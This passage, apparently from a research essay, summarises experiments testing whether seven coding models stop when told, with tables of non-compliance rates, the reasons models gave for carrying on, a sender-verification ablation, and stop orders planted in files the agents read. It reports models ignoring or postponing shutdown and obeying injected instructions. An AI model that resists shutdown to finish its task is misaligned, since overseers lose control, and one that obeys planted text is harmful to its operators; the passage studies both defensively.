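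The recordings came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes faults in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for 63,000 tests in total.

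The requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production emergency, a scheduled shutdown, a warning that the budget was nearly spent, and news that somebody had cancelled the task. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
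| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Most models stopped almost every time. Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer relatives of two of the models that resisted shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' tests, but the two sets of tests differ too much to show that the newer models have improved.

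Some rates were much higher than the averages. In SWE-chat, Qwen ignored or put off 18.2% of plain orders to stop, and Kimi did the same with 7.4% of requests that mentioned a production emergency. A model's behaviour in one setting was also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Qwen was 13 times as likely to disobey on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench.

In most cases of disobedience on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without explicitly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them. In SWE-chat, however, about 70% of the failures were explicit refusals or postponements.

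### Why the models carried on

The researchers used another AI model to sort the reasons the models gave for disobeying. The table shows the main reasons as percentages of the failures in each setting.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
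| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

In the first two rows together, unfinished work accounts for between 26% and 34% of the failures. The fourth row may be mostly confusion about which option to choose, so the SWE-chat figures probably overstate resistance a little. Biyani and colleagues point out that a stated reason may not be the real cause of the behaviour.

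Some models treated a stop request as a deadline. When Kimi received the budget warning, which included an instruction to stop at once, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Of the six requests, this warning had the highest disobedience rate on SWE-bench, at 1.5%.

The models readily stopped when the task was cancelled, even though the cancellation message was the only one of the six that didn't tell them to stop. This supports the idea that many failures occurred because the models prioritized finishing the work.

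An upkeep agent would have a different mix of reasons for not stopping. Its job is never nearly finished, so it can't ask for five more minutes to complete it. But it could say at any point in its mandate that the task comes first, and in the cold store it would be right that stopping damages the task.

### Checking who sent the order

Biyani and colleagues also ran their two benchmarks without the signature check, so that the request arrived as plain text from an unknown sender. The overall failure rate rose from about 2% to 12%. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, Kimi's from 3.9% to 29.1% and Fable 5's from 0% to 23.0%. DeepSeek's fell from 8.5% to 6.7%, a change within the margin of error.

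Not all of these higher rates reflect resistance to shutdown. A controller has some reason to be suspicious of an anonymous message telling it to stop, and may be right to ignore it.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the check itself, because the runs without it also lacked the instructions that identified a trusted operator and the reminder that a check was available. On Terminal-Bench, few of the models that called a request suspicious had used the check to verify it. Simply being told about a trusted operator may have helped.

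The model sometimes disobeyed even after receiving confirmation that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender is a poor explanation for those failures. Such cases made up 60.8% of the failures in SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench.

### Obeying the wrong person

A model can also stop too readily. The researchers hid an emergency halt instruction in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, again without a signature check. The right response in this case was to continue the task.

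| Model | Failed to obey genuine requests | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that obeyed genuine requests more reliably tended to be easier for an outsider to stop. DeepSeek did best on the two measures together, but its lead is uncertain because each model received only 32 planted requests.

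An agent responsible for upkeep can do as much harm by obeying an unauthorized stop order as by ignoring an authorized one. The cold-store agent could mistake a sentence in a supplier's delivery note for a stop order, shut down and leave the food to spoil. Operators should therefore send stop orders through a separate channel, so that obedience doesn't depend on how a model interprets text.

### From coding tasks to upkeep

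These experiments mostly address the first test in the checklist, whether the agent stops when told, and cover only part of it. Biyani and colleagues recorded a model's answer to one request and blocked any commands it tried to issue, so an answer of "stop" doesn't show that everything the agent had started would also stop.

They also acknowledge that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking. Their results therefore provide no evidence about the second test, which an agent can fail even if it obeys every order.

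The models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was above 0.94 for both benchmarks but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to everyday behaviour.

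A larger limitation is that the models in the shutdown experiments were following instructions to do a bounded task. They had not learned an objective of keeping something at a set point from a deviation penalty. Their finished work stayed done when they stopped, and nothing got worse while they were off. Low rates of disobedience in coding tasks are good news about current models, but they don't show how an agent trained for upkeep would respond to being told to stop.

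Biyani and colleagues do not mention testing shutdown on a homeostatic agent, but their method could be used to do so. Researchers could insert stop requests into the saved runs from BioBlue, before and after a model starts to drift. With each request, they could tell the model that the level will hold by itself, that another controller will take over, or that nobody will take over. A model that acts on the deviation penalty should resist most when nobody will take over, and hardly at all when the level will hold. A model that simply follows instructions should stop in all three cases.
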